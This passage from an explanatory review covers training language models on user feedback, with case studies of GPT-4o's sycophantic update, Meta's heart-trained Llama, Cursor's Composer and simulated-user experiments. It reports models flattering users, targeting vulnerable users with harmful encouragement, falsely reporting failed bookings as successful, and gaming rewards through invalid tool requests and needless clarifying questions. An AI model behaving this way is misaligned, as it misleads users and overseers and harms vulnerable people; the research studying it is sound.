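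All the users in these experiments were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shoppers, and the better reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the polite exit that had caused the earlier collapse. Real customers may be less polite, or may check their email for a cancellation notice before saying thank you, so the 80% figure could be very different for them. The argument from Bayes' rule would still apply wherever they can't check.

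A hidden outcome may also become clear later, when the customer arrives at the airport or returns the wrong shoes. Kongsilp suggests training on these later actions instead of on customers' words, but hasn't tried it. Training on customers' thanks can also encourage flattery, which is a separate problem from customers not knowing what happened.

### Which questions favour which judge

| Question | Better judge | Main exception |
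|---|---|---|
| Taste: is this how I like it? | The user | An outsider can check a preference that the user has written down |
| Intent: is this what I meant? | The user | Users may not have worked out what they want |
| Feeling: how did this make me feel? | The user | Nobody can check the user's report |
| Fact: is this true? | An outsider with expertise and time | Some users are the experts, or know facts about their own lives |
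| Hidden outcome: did it happen? | Anyone who can see the record | Annotators who read only the conversation know no more than the user |
| Effect on others: does this harm anyone? | The people affected, or an outsider with guidelines | The user may know those people best |

A user's satisfaction depends on both intent and outcome, so the two are easy to confuse. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), language models play different kinds of user, including a customer who doubts themselves and wants a fact checked against their order record. Assistants completed this customer's tasks more fully than other customers', scoring 79 out of 100, but they got their lowest score, 37, for meeting the customer's needs. An outsider who checked only task completion would have missed how poorly the assistants met those needs.

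*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that some of these users were dissatisfied with tasks the agent had completed in full. Others thought a failed task was done, in some cases because the agent had misreported the outcome. A developer can trust users about what they wanted and still check whether the agent did it.

Satisfied users are least reliable as judges when an answer could harm someone else. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both of their collections. In the examples they read, they found people praising chatbots for answering requests the chatbots should have refused. Some did this to coax the chatbot into going further. These users knew what they wanted and got it. A contractor with guidelines is a better judge of such an answer, though the contractor is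 usually not the person it would harm either.

When the woman cut "a better place" from the condolence letter, she was judging how her colleague would feel. On that point she was an outsider too, though better informed than the contractor. Only the colleague could say whether the letter comforted her, and the developer has no record of what she thought.

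## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for avoiding complaints?

Kongsilp's simulated customers gave misleading feedback because they were polite or couldn't see the result. Rewarding a model for getting fewer complaints creates a different problem, because the model's own behaviour partly determines whether people complain.

A correction is good evidence as long as the system only observes it. The robot carrying the coffee mug changed its weights when someone pushed it, but it got no reward for being pushed less. Misra and colleagues' third method, which trains a model to write drafts that will need little editing, does give such a reward. A developer who uses it hopes that the model will make fewer mistakes. But a mistake has to pass through several steps before it counts as a complaint:

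chance of a recorded complaint = chance of a flaw × chance that the user notices it × chance that they object × chance that the software counts the objection

Suppose that 20% of answers have a flaw, that users notice half of the flaws and object to half of those they notice, and that the software counts every objection. The complaint rate is then 5%. A model that makes half as many mistakes brings it down to 2.5%. So does a model whose mistakes are half as easy to notice, or whose users are half as willing to object, and all three earn the same reward. (Users also complain about good answers, such as justified refusals, and a model can prevent those complaints by giving in.)

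Feedback gaming is behaviour that earns good feedback without serving the person who gives it. Training makes whatever preceded good feedback more likely, so this can happen without any intent. If people edit a draft less when the model assures them that the wording is tasteful, the model will give more assurances, and the woman with the condolence letter may leave in the phrase "a better place".

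### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

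OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

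Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had also just added to the training.

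The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testers, and let users volunteer for early trials. It also said behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

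OpenAI has said less about how it now uses the clicks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it had "changed how we use feedback", without specifying the change, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

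Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In a cleaner experiment, researchers at Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to users' approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can show approval by attaching a heart to an answer, which they do for about one answer in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They combined it with two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each version of the Llama model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

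| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The helpfulness score comes from the annotator-trained reward model and reflects answers in general, including the great majority that would never get a heart. So the most heavily trained version became less helpful overall while gaining few hearts.

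The model learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

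The heart model also sometimes penalised valid refusals, the same bias that Peng and colleagues found in users' complaints. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

Han and colleagues consider the middle version a healthy compromise. Its worst habit was easy to measure by counting how often the model said "bye", but a habit that shows up with only a few users is harder to detect.

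### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training from its developer. Other language models played the users, who wanted support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or answers to political questions. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, repeating the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

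At first, harmful answers could win approval from all the simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging self-destructive choices, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political views. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma 2, changed in the same way. The experiment shows how quickly ordinary training can produce behaviour that earns approval, even when the model's safety training discourages it. It doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful answers, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

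The researchers then changed the mix of users in the conversations about personal problems so that most were sensible. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still answering the rest appropriately. It learned this even when the researchers didn't tell it outright which users were gullible.

A little arithmetic explains why so small a minority is enough. Suppose that a harmful answer gains g points of reward with a vulnerable user and loses c points with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, giving that answer to everyone changes the average reward by

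0.02g − 0.98c

which is positive only if g is more than 49 times c. If the model can tell them apart, it can give the harmful answer to the 2% alone. The change is then 0.02g, which is positive however small the minority is.

Two remedies worked only partly. The first was to mix in standard safety training data. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, although the model scored better on safety benchmarks. The second was to have an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then began discouraging people from booking at all, which the judge had more trouble recognising as harmful.

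Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The model's written reasoning wasn't a dependable check either, because it nearly always justified the harmful answers as being for the user's own good.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test real users and that the advice task was unrealistic. They also expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but in exploratory runs of up to ten turns they found no significant increase, possibly because training became unstable.

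### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool, trains its model Composer on the reactions of people using it for their work. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards. After collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions, it adjusts the model, tests the result for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so each version learns from reactions to itself or to a very similar version. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

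In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both figures could also improve if the model avoided difficult edits, which it did at one stage.

Cursor's model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool request, so Composer received no penalty for a failed task if it had made such a request. Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. This changed only the last step between a flaw and a recorded complaint, where the software counts the objection. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid requests as bad outcomes.

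The other problem was that Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were probably useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop while monitoring the model and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

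Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get things done and will object, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is a fair point about coding, where users tend to notice broken software. But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of these cases it didn't. The reward favoured broken requests and needless questions even though real users were receiving them. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions by monitoring the editing rate. Someone who comes away from a conversation with a false belief may never report a problem.

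### Do outside annotators reward flattery too?

Outsiders can also prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ordinary comparisons will make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If p is the chance that it agrees before this training, their result can be written as

odds of agreeing after training = p / (1 − p) × M_agree / M_correct

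Here M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, and M_correct is the same average over answers that correct the user. As in the InstructGPT procedure, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose that agreeing answers always score one point higher. With β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterward. If the developer halves β, which doubles the reward's influence, the rate of agreement rises to 65%. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% with β = 1, so a model that is confident about the facts has some protection. The averages also give extra weight to very high scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score better on average.

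Shapira and colleagues measured how common such a bias is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Conventional reward models can therefore encourage flattery too, though they scored the corrections higher on most of these prompts.

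*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports people's ratings of flattery from three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

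| Effect of a flattering reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality, in points out of 7 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering replies more. In both the first experiment and the one about their own conflicts, they were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions.

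Flattery had the smallest effect on rated quality for real conflicts, where it should have had the largest if a personal stake made people fonder of flattery. But even participants who read about someone else's conflict were asked to imagine it as their own, which blurs the comparison. The alternative to flattery was also severe. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the live chatbot was told to treat the user's actions either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have been marking down harshness rather than rewarding flattery, and participants might have rated a neutral chatbot differently from both.

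In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

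The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to bring out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times and used the reward model's scores to select among the answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that raw user ratings are the riskier signal, but the two tests used different conversations, and users never rated a better answer to the same message. People in distress may also rate a chatbot's answers more generously whatever it says.

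Users and annotators differ most clearly in what the model can find out about them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Users reveal their beliefs and worries in the conversation, so a model can learn to treat the vulnerable 2% differently from everyone else. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were an exception among annotators because they rated answers to their own requests, so a model could target them as it could users.

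People who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconceptions in those questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe. The newsletter Interconnects made a similar guess after the GPT-4o episode. Nobody in these studies tested it. A simple experiment would be to ask both the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers to rate the same answers, then train one reward model on each set of ratings.

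Repeated contact gives the model still more information about the user. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

### Ways to weaken the incentive

One remedy is to ask for the judgement later, though this helps only if the person eventually finds out that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases of people who had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners or relatives, and who often regretted it immediately ("it wasn't me"). Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's help in a way that didn't reflect their values, so people do mark the model down once they see the result. But when users had come to believe something false, ratings were above average, and most users showed no regret.

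What the developer measures later also matters. Return visits are easy to count, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. A model rewarded for bringing people back could learn similar habits to one rewarded for hearts. Cursor's plan is more promising. As its model takes on longer tasks, users will judge finished work instead of single edits, which should give fewer but clearer signals.

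A developer can also use evidence that the model can't influence by talking to the user, such as the airline's record of whether a booking exists. Questions of taste have no such record, but the developer can still keep users' reactions out of training and use them only to evaluate finished models. When Han and colleagues' heart model was used this way, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts. But a company that keeps releasing whichever version users like best is still selecting for approval, though more slowly. OpenAI made this kind of selection when it decided to release the GPT-4o update.

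Outside checks work best on overt harm. The LLM judges in Williams and colleagues' study could detect when a model encouraged a dangerous habit, but they often missed subtler steering. General benchmarks don't include the users with whom the model misbehaves, so someone has to inspect conversations like those in the training data, and usually only the developer has them. A check must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI released the update even though its testers had noticed that something was off.

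The remaining option is to limit how strongly the signal shapes the model. Han and colleagues tried several weights for the signal, but goodbyes nearly tripled even at the lower one. They suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a model couldn't make up for a useless answer with a warm farewell.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

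λ = β log(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreeing answers score one point higher, λ is exactly one point, which cancels the advantage. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from agreeing more often than it did before training. They haven't tested it by training a model, and it requires software that can detect agreement with a false belief. People can express agreement indirectly, for instance by accepting the way a question is framed, and a model trained with an imperfect detector would be rewarded for whatever agreement the detector missed.

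## Should one person's corrections change the system for everyone?

A correction can be right for one person but wrong as a general rule. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to leave the cheese out of every pasta recipe would annoy most people who asked for one. If the user had instead complained that the recipe left out the cooking time, learning to include it would have helped everybody.

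A language model screened real complaints and classified 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as right and 7.3% as wrong. The annotator didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 6.7%.

That is a decent filter, but some personal tastes will still get through. The published figures don't break down the wrong verdicts by type. If half of them were personal tastes mistaken for general complaints, then out of 1,000 complaints, 479 would be classed as general, and about 36 of those, or one in 13, would be personal tastes.

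A yes-or-no filter also misses the cases in between. The pasta cook may be vegan, or may just have a vegan guest tonight. If it's a guest, the correction shouldn't affect even the cook's own next recipe. The woman who cut "a better place" from her condolence letter might want the phrase in a letter to someone else.

### Three places to keep a correction

A developer can store a user's correction in written notes about that user, in a reward model for that user, or in the model's shared weights, the numbers that shape its answers to everyone.

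| Where the correction goes | Main risk | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or memory for one user | The model applies a note too widely, or defers to a mistaken belief | Edit or delete the note |
| A reward model for one user | It fits a few past judgements too closely, and the user can't read what it learned | Reset it and start again |
| The shared weights | One group's taste becomes everyone's default | Retrain the model or restore an earlier version |

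*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that a model carries from one session to the next. After each session, the model writes down the user's preferences for working together, such as wanting key takeaways at the end of an answer. It sees all its notes at the start of the next session, and at each turn a language model picks out the relevant ones.

The researchers tested this on 100 simulated users, who each had three preferences and worked through 20 problems from each of five test sets. Users of Llama 3.3 70B solved 46.4% of the problems with notes and 41.8% without, and notes reduced how often they had to restate a preference from three times per session to about two. The test favoured memory, because the simulated users refused to learn anything from an answer that broke their preferences. Even so, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did slightly worse with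 notes until the researchers trained it to write better ones.

Nineteen people then tried assistants with and without notes over three sessions. By the third session, a coding conversation took a median of 6 turns with notes and 10 without. Participants said that the notes helped less when the type of task changed, and that a remembered preference worked less well than a restated one. The study shows that notes can save people from repeating themselves. It does not show that the notes capture what people care about, because participants were acting out preferences from the researchers' list.

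In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a shared language model writes several answers and a reward model for the individual user picks the best. This limits the damage a bad reward model can do, since it can choose only among answers the shared model wrote. But *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may overfit to those judgements and amplify extreme preferences.

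Changes to the shared weights are the hardest to undo selectively. When an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, OpenAI restored the whole previous version, which also removed the update's other changes.

### Who gives feedback?

If a developer trains the shared weights on users' feedback, the people who give the most feedback have the most influence. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in only 2% of conversations.

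When the researchers instead had a language model judge the tone of the developers' messages, it found feedback in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. This implicit feedback provides a much larger sample, but it can still miss the unhappiest people, because they may stop using the assistant. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the second (a correlation of 0.15).

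People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues note that users choose whether to rate Claude's answers, and may do so mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. About a third of those who had given no feedback said they hadn't known they could.

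The survey's sample wasn't representative. Most respondents were young men, but so were most ChatGPT users at the time. The survey found few differences in feedback between demographic groups. So there is some evidence that heavy users and people with technical experience are overrepresented in feedback, but not that men give more feedback than women who use the chatbot equally often.

The design of the feedback form affects what people report. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the shopping site eBay. They inspected 40 products with AI features, asked 24 eBay staff to assess a selection of the feedback forms, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The users readily clicked thumbs-down on an unhelpful answer. When an answer seemed harmful, some ignored the thumbs, which they saw as just a vote, and searched the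 menus for a more serious way to report it.

Many existing feedback forms asked about accuracy and tone but didn't list bias or harm as options. Some of the 13 users doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. A list of preset complaints made them more confident, because they thought it would help the company send each complaint to the right team. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people give better feedback, and found that their feedback became more specific but took more effort.

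### What recruitment can and can't fix

A developer who pays annotators can choose them. In 2024, Kirk and others released PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment data set, whose annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India earned 28 to 90 dollars an hour. The table compares both data sets with the data from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants.

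| Data set | Annotators | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

PRISM covers many countries, but *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country data set, criticises it for leaning heavily towards Western ones.

Recruiting a wide range of people doesn't help much if they all have to choose between similar answers. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers ranged from traditional to secular, and from stressing security to stressing self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional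 one only 15% of the time.

In one of the researchers' examples, which is close to the condolence letter, someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". They may want an answer that affirms their faith or one that leaves religion out. If all four draft answers are secular, a religious annotator can't choose one that affirms their faith. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

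Users who edit an answer can add something the model didn't offer. For example, a woman could add a story about a bicycle that wasn't in any of the drafts. Edits can therefore reveal an answer nobody had thought to include, while diverse annotators are most useful for finding out which of several known answers different people prefer.

### How averaging buries a minority

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that ordinary RLHF is unfair to minorities, even when their preferences are perfectly consistent, because it weights each preference by how often it appears in the data.

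The effect can be worse than proportional. Suppose that 80% of comparisons come from people who want a secular reply to a message about grief, and 20% from people who want a religious one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the secular reply a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. Reinforcement learning with penalty strength β changes the model's behaviour as follows:

odds of a secular reply after training = odds before × exp(1.39/β) = odds before × 4^(1/β)

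If the model starts with even odds and β is 1, it will write the secular reply 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1 in favor of the secular reply, and religious users get the reply they want only 6% of the time, even though they make up a fifth of the data and none of them changed their mind or made a mistake.

Averaging people's judgements is harmless when they want the same thing. A database command that deletes the wrong accounts is bad for everyone, and pooling many judgements helps to cancel out individual errors. Averaging does damage when it treats a real difference between people as noise. Choosing the majority's answer is also a decision about whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about contractors' labels, saying that a developer can't assume they represent society's preferences.

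*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers the objection that today's models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. It argues that users can't compare their chatbot with a better-fitting one they have never tried, and that overall satisfaction figures hide the people whom the average serves badly. This is a persuasive reason to distrust the satisfaction figures, but it doesn't show how much those people would gain from a better-fitting chatbot.

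*PAFO* (2026) reports that even personalised reward models predict the preferences of minority users less accurately than those of majority users, because fewer people in the training data resemble them. It proposes dividing the data into groups, from minority to majority preferences, and training a separate reward model for each.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also takes a middle course, using a small set of reward functions that disagree about as often as people do. In the grief example, four of five equally weighted functions could favour the secular reply and one the religious reply. The set is small partly to avoid the echo chambers that a separate function for each person might create.

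### How fitting each user can go wrong

A user's wishes may be mistaken, self-serving or bad for someone else. A model that remembers a user's views has more chances to agree with those views.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They later asked a model a question that the belief would mislead it on. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. Their moral questions were dilemmas on which most people agree about the right answer.

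With the earlier conversation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. When Mem0, a commercial memory system, condensed the conversation into notes, the rate rose to 41.2%. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The notes tended to preserve what the user had said and drop the assistant's objections. In a further test, Mem0's figure was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken user (43.7%) or challenged them (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake. Users can therefore easily correct a wrong note about themselves if they realise it is wrong.

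In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with real people. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges, then tested how models gave personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. They made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, so a model can be given a user's profile without becoming more agreeable, at least on this test.

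Agreement matters most when someone else is involved. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, uses the term "value-level sycophancy" for always taking the user's side in moral or social disputes. If a man tells his assistant about a quarrel with his sister, the assistant may remember his account, his temper and his view of what siblings owe each other. His sister isn't part of the conversation, so she can't correct any of this. Cooper and Zafiroglu make the same point about the wider public, who can't use a chatbot's feedback buttons without first becoming users.

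Supporters of personalisation often propose safety rules that apply to everyone, with freedom for the assistant to adapt to each user in other ways. Such rules would stop it from helping a man threaten his sister after a quarrel, but they probably wouldn't stop it from telling him, week after week, that the quarrel was her fault. Protecting her requires a shared standard of fairness to people outside the conversation, and her brother's corrections are a poor source for it. Outside annotators are better placed to supply that standard, though they know neither sibling.

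A reasonable approach is to apply corrections about taste and manner only to the user who made them, and to add corrections about facts and the treatment of other people to the shared model after someone has checked them. People will still disagree about where some corrections belong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat the request for vegan pasta as a personal matter, but a user who thinks it wrong to kill animals may believe the request should apply to everyone. Using a filter that classifies it as a taste means taking a side in that disagreement.

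### Consent and privacy

Most of the feedback forms that Frik and colleagues examined didn't explain whether a complaint would change the model for all users or only adjust the complainer's own recommendations. They also didn't explain who would see the complaint or what data would go with it. Some showed a privacy notice only after the user's thumbs-down had gone through. Many products gave users no way to withdraw feedback. The eBay prototype had an "Unsend" link that disappeared after six seconds.

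Most of the 13 users expected eBay to receive the conversation along with their complaint. Only two mentioned that it might also get data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. Few objected to being identifiable, and some preferred it because eBay could then contact them. Still, giving feedback can have consequences that users don't expect. For example, Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, according to Sharma and colleagues.

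Paid annotators have at least agreed to supply training data, but some contractors read users' chats, and those users may not know about it. Annotation projects collect personal data too. Zhang and colleagues invited people to talk to the model about what mattered to them, including religion, family and politics, and then published the data set.

Personal notes keep a correction out of the shared model, but they create a detailed record of one person's habits and values. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) recommends letting users see and control their preference profiles. It also suggests technical protections such as federated learning, which trains on people's own devices so the raw data stays there, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

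These measures protect the user, but the notes can also be about other people. If the woman's assistant records that her colleague has lost her father and isn't religious, it holds sensitive information about someone who never agreed to it and has no profile to inspect. The woman can delete that note, but if the developer has already trained the shared weights on her edit, deleting the conversation won't remove what the model learned from it.

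### When a few users act together

Few users give feedback, so a small organised group can have a large influence on a shared model. If users rate 0.6% of a million answers, the developer has 6,000 ratings. A group that adds 600 ratings, all pushing the same way, supplies about 9% of the new total. On a narrow subject that few others rate, the same group could easily be the majority. In a personal system, false feedback mostly worsens the results of the user who gives it.

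*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists strategic reporting among the problems that RLHF shares with voting, but doesn't measure how common it is. Developers can limit how much any one account counts, and compare users' ratings with those of people they recruited themselves. Telling a campaign from a real minority is harder, because both can look like a small group that consistently disagrees with everyone else. A filter that removes a campaign may also remove a minority's views.

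## How stable are people's judgements about their own values?

A correction is useful only if the user would still stand by it later, whether a developer keeps it in that user's notes or trains the shared model on it. If the woman had reopened the draft of her condolence letter a week after sending it, she might have cut "a better place" again, or she might have left it in.

### Reliability and validity

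A judgement is reliable if the person gives the same answer when asked again, and valid if the answer reflects what they value. Neither guarantees the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". If the developer wanted to know which answers gave emotional support, this annotator could give identical scores every week, but the scores would measure how informative the answers were.

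Answers can also be valid without being reliable. Someone who is torn about religious language in condolence letters but leans slightly against it might, if asked ten times, reject it six times and accept it four. Any one answer is a poor guide to the next, but the ten together accurately show the slight leaning. The inconsistency reflects what the person values, and a better question wouldn't remove it.

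Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used data sets seldom include the same person rating the same answer twice, so developers can rarely check either property.

### Measuring how often people change their answers

The simplest measure is response stability:

response stability = number of times the person gave their most common answer / number of times they saw the question

Someone who picks patient A in 8 of 10 showings has a response stability of 0.8. With two options, the measure can't fall below 0.5, and it slightly overstates how stable people's choices are. A person who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would score about 0.62 on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

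Studies that ask a question only twice report how often the two answers match, which is lower than how often a person gives their usual answer. If a person has an 80% chance of picking A each time, the chance of two matching answers is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Some agreement is due to chance, and researchers often subtract it:

corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

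Agreement can be corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and chance alone would give 0.5, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If chance alone would give 0.7, the same observed agreement would give a corrected score of only 0.33.

### Who should get the kidney?

The most detailed evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, a moral question with no agreed answer. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. They showed six pairs of patients repeatedly, shuffling the layout to make them harder to recognise.

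People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once.

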